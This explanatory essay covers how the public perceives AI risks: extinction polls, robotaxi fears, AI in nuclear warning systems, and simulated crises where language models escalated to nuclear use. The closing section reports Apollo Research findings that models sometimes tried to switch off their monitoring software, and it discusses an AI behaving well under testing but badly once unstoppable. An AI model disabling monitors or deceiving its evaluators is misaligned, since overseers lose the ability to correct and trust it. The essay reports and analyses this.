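People don't fear risks in proportion to the number of deaths they cause. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. The first, dread, is high for risks that seem uncontrollable, unfair, deadly and able to kill many people at once. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for risks that seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science.

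In a 1987 review, Slovic reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed the number of deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, experts ranked motor vehicles as the riskiest and nuclear power 20th, while members of an American women's civic group ranked nuclear power first.

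Driving a car yourself is familiar and inspires little dread, although more than 35,000 people die on American roads each year. A robotaxi that hits someone causes the same kind of injury, but the technology is new and the passenger has no control. Slovic argued that people also react to an accident as a signal of what may come. A train crash can kill many people without changing how people see trains, while the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but turned much of the public against nuclear power. This may partly explain why the Cruise accident had such large consequences.

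Whether people choose a risk also affects how readily they accept it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as living near a power station. The multiple is doubtful, because Starr inferred it from rough data on a few activities. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that people object to many imposed risks for other reasons, such as their potential to kill large numbers at once.

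People can choose to avoid some of the risks of AI in driving and medicine. They can decide not to ride in a robotaxi, though they may still have to cycle beside one, and they can refuse to have AI read their scans only if someone tells them it will. Extinction would be imposed on everyone, including people who had never used AI.

Both theories seem to predict that extinction should frighten people more than any other risk from AI, because it would kill the most people, it would be completely new, and nobody could opt out. Yet extinction usually ranks below more ordinary harms in polls that ask about several risks. This is probably because people have to find a danger believable before they dread it. Slovic's participants mostly rated hazards that already existed, whereas many people think of extinction by AI as science fiction.

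### How many people expect extinction?

News reports in November 2025 said that 53% of Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. The figure comes from a survey by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to "come true at some point in the future". One prediction was "AI will destroy humanity". Only 20% called it very likely, and another 34% called it somewhat likely. (The two add up to 53% because of rounding.)

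"Somewhat likely" is a vague answer, and other results from the same question suggest that people used it loosely. 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that people couldn't control it. So at least 24% thought both likely, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile. Many respondents probably meant only that each one could happen.

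Some later polls asked about concern, which doesn't require a view on likelihood. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 18% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The total of 45% was up from 36% in late 2024, as reported by MarketingProfs, and the rise is probably too large to be due to chance.

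The increase seems to be mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Nothing about the technology explains why only liberals became more concerned, so part of the change may reflect politics.

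Three more polls followed the public warnings that current and former Anthropic employees gave in September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of 2,064 adults surveyed for Politico said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The newest poll, conducted in October for ABC News and The Washington Post and described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The lowest figure comes from a slightly earlier survey of 3,008 registered voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

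| Poll of Americans | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico poll in Blaze Media, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
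| YouGov, spring 2026 | Concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
| ABC News poll in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | A "high risk of human extinction" | 33% |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The drop from 73% in September to 33% in October mostly reflects a difference in what the polls asked. The 73% includes anyone who was somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, while the 33% includes only those who thought the risk was high. A person who put the chance of extinction at 5% could belong to the first group and not the second. Attention to the September warnings may also have faded a little.

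Some survey answers about human extinction are logically inconsistent. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, the first figure ought to be at least as high, though the gap is small enough to be chance. AI researchers gave similarly inconsistent answers in a 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, but researchers who answered a narrower question, about this happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%.

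### Believing it and acting on it

Most people who expect extinction don't treat it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but most of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters.

Perhaps these voters think politicians can't do anything about it, or that it's a long way off. They may also not have meant it. It's easy to agree in a survey that something terrible is likely, and somebody who really expected to die because of AI would probably behave differently.

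People can refuse a robotaxi ride and take a bus instead, but they can't opt out of human extinction. Someone who refuses the ride may fear a crash, but they may also be loyal to taxi drivers or dislike being filmed. Although 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, these figures don't show that people fear robotaxis more. The first measures discomfort with a personal choice, while the second measures a belief about the future. Researchers can check only the first against behavior, by watching whether people get into the car.

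The spring 2026 YouGov survey allows a somewhat better comparison because it used the same scale for several concerns. It found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, while 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". Much of that decline would involve decisions about loans, jobs and benefits rather than life and death. Still, more people seem to be concerned about machines taking over decisions than about machines killing everyone.

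Neither fear ranks near the top for Americans. In Chapman University's 2026 survey, corrupt government officials came first, AI "harming the political process" third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Some researchers and campaigners have argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, others read headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read headlines about AI's benefits. The researchers then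 measured participants' concern about various risks.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that study participants were much more concerned about problems like biased decisions and job losses than about a threat to human survival, whatever they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

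This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each new worry pushes out an old one. But participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, so the experiments couldn't show the effect of months of news about extinction. They also couldn't show whether legislators or journalists, who have limited time, neglect hospital software while they deal with superintelligence, because participants could rate every risk as very worrying without having to choose between them. The headlines about present harms weren't about diagnosis, driving or weapons, so applying the result to those fields takes some guesswork.

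A test that forces people to choose comes closer to how attention works in politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test of 1,063 Americans, run in October 2025. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

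Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

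The researchers work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted to find messages that would build support for regulating AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so the result doesn't favor their cause. But they go too far in calling messages about extinction ineffective. Their method only compares messages with each other, so something would rank last even if every message worked well. Each theme had three messages, so bad writing could also lower a whole theme's ranking, as one odd message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

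They also wrote in late 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about extinction. YouGov's 2026 figures now provide that evidence, at least among liberals. People may therefore respond more to warnings from well-known insiders than to a sentence in a message test.

### Robotaxis and AI "out of control"

A November 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Беспилотное такси — страшно интересно*, seemed to show a direct link between the two fears. It reported that 60% of Russians are afraid of driverless taxis because AI might escape human control, citing a survey of 1,800 people by the polling company Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science.

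Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) quotes the question, which asked whether fears that the further development of AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. It didn't mention taxis. Of respondents, 18% said the fears were definitely justified and 41% said somewhat justified, the same percentages that Kommersant gives for taxis. In a separate question, 46% said they would ride in a driverless taxi and 42% said they would refuse. Kommersant appears to have merged the two questions.

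Older Russians were more likely than younger ones to think fears of losing control were justified, and less likely to say they would take the ride. Among those over 60, 68% thought the fears were justified and 39% would take the ride. Among those under 30, the figures were 49% and 59%. But this may be because older people are warier of new technology in general. At least 5% of Russians thought the fears were justified but would still get into the taxi, and the true share could be much larger.

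### False alarms and nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is the clearest case where an ordinary delegated decision could cause a catastrophe. Satellites and radar detect something, software classifies it as a missile or not, officers judge how serious the warning is, and a leader decides whether to respond. Reading a medical scan or choosing a target involves the same steps, but here the leader may have only minutes and can't take back a launch.

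This can go wrong even if the machine has no aims of its own. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed them. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov had independent information, which the officers who approved the strike on Minab seem to have lacked.

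AI might improve on the software of 1983, but when real attacks are rare, even a very accurate program can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, while a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. An AI that dismissed 99% of the false alarms would still let ten through in that time, so ten of the 11 warnings that reached a leader would be false. A leader who had learned to trust the AI because it was nearly always right might not hesitate enough.

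There is no public evidence that any country lets AI launch nuclear weapons by itself. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out the most obvious danger, but AI could still interpret warnings or recommend a response. A president who acts on a false warning has only formal control of the decision.

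Automated systems could also cause a disaster by acting too quickly for people to intervene. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which each side's military systems respond to the other's moves before anyone understands what is happening. Such a war would be harder to contain than a market crash, because stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, while a missile strike is irreversible.

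Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, with actions ranging from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in a simulated nuclear crisis. In nearly all 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in to its opponent.

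These results are a good reason not to let a chatbot manage a crisis, but a poor basis for estimating the risk of war. The models may have responded as if the exercise were fiction, in which crises usually get worse. Small changes in the instructions can change their behavior, and the researchers chose which actions were available. Escalation in a game also shows only that a model plays the role badly or aggressively, not that it seeks power.

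Neither result includes a comparison with human players, who also sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' choices, but they could be more aggressive and varied from model to model.

Even a full nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would leave perhaps three billion survivors, who might eventually rebuild. Such a war would be far worse than anything else that could follow from a machine misreading its sensors, but it would still not be the permanent end that people who fear extinction have in mind.

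### Are small failures a warning of a large one?

People who worry about extinction often point to failures like those on the roads and in war. They argue that if companies and armies can't control fairly simple systems, they will do worse with systems smarter than people. Several weaknesses would matter in both cases. Reviewers stop checking a machine that is usually right, identical copies fail together, and companies under pressure from competitors hide bad news, as Cruise did.

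The opposing view is that these failures weaken the case for fearing extinction. When a car stops on a teenager's foot or a program misses a tumour, the machine is neither cunning nor trying to harm anyone. The extinction argument depends on extremely capable machines, and these blunders show that machines often aren't that capable. People have also found and fixed faults in self-driving cars, which now crash less than human drivers. On this view, people will find and fix the faults in powerful AI in the same way.

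That last point depends on having survivable failures to learn from. Waymo could improve its cars because each mistake hurt at most a few people. A machine with aims of its own might also behave well while people were testing it and badly once they could no longer stop it, so a long record of safe behavior would be misleading. Robotaxis have shown no sign of this, but the argument is about a different sort of system.

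The two sides are partly talking about different things. Missed tumours and crashes are almost no evidence about whether future machines will have dangerous goals, but they are fairly good evidence about how people behave, including how quickly a company reports a fault and whether a regulator can make the company stop. The Pentagon's delay in publishing its report on Minab is a bad sign in that respect.

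Tests that look directly for dangerous behaviour are better evidence about the machines themselves. In December 2024, for example, Apollo Research, a research organisation, reported that some language models, when given a goal, occasionally tried to switch off software that was monitoring them. The researchers had set up artificial situations to provoke this, so we can't tell from the results how often it would happen in ordinary use. But even one case of a model working around the people in charge of it is more relevant to the risk of extinction than rear-end collisions are, however many occur.
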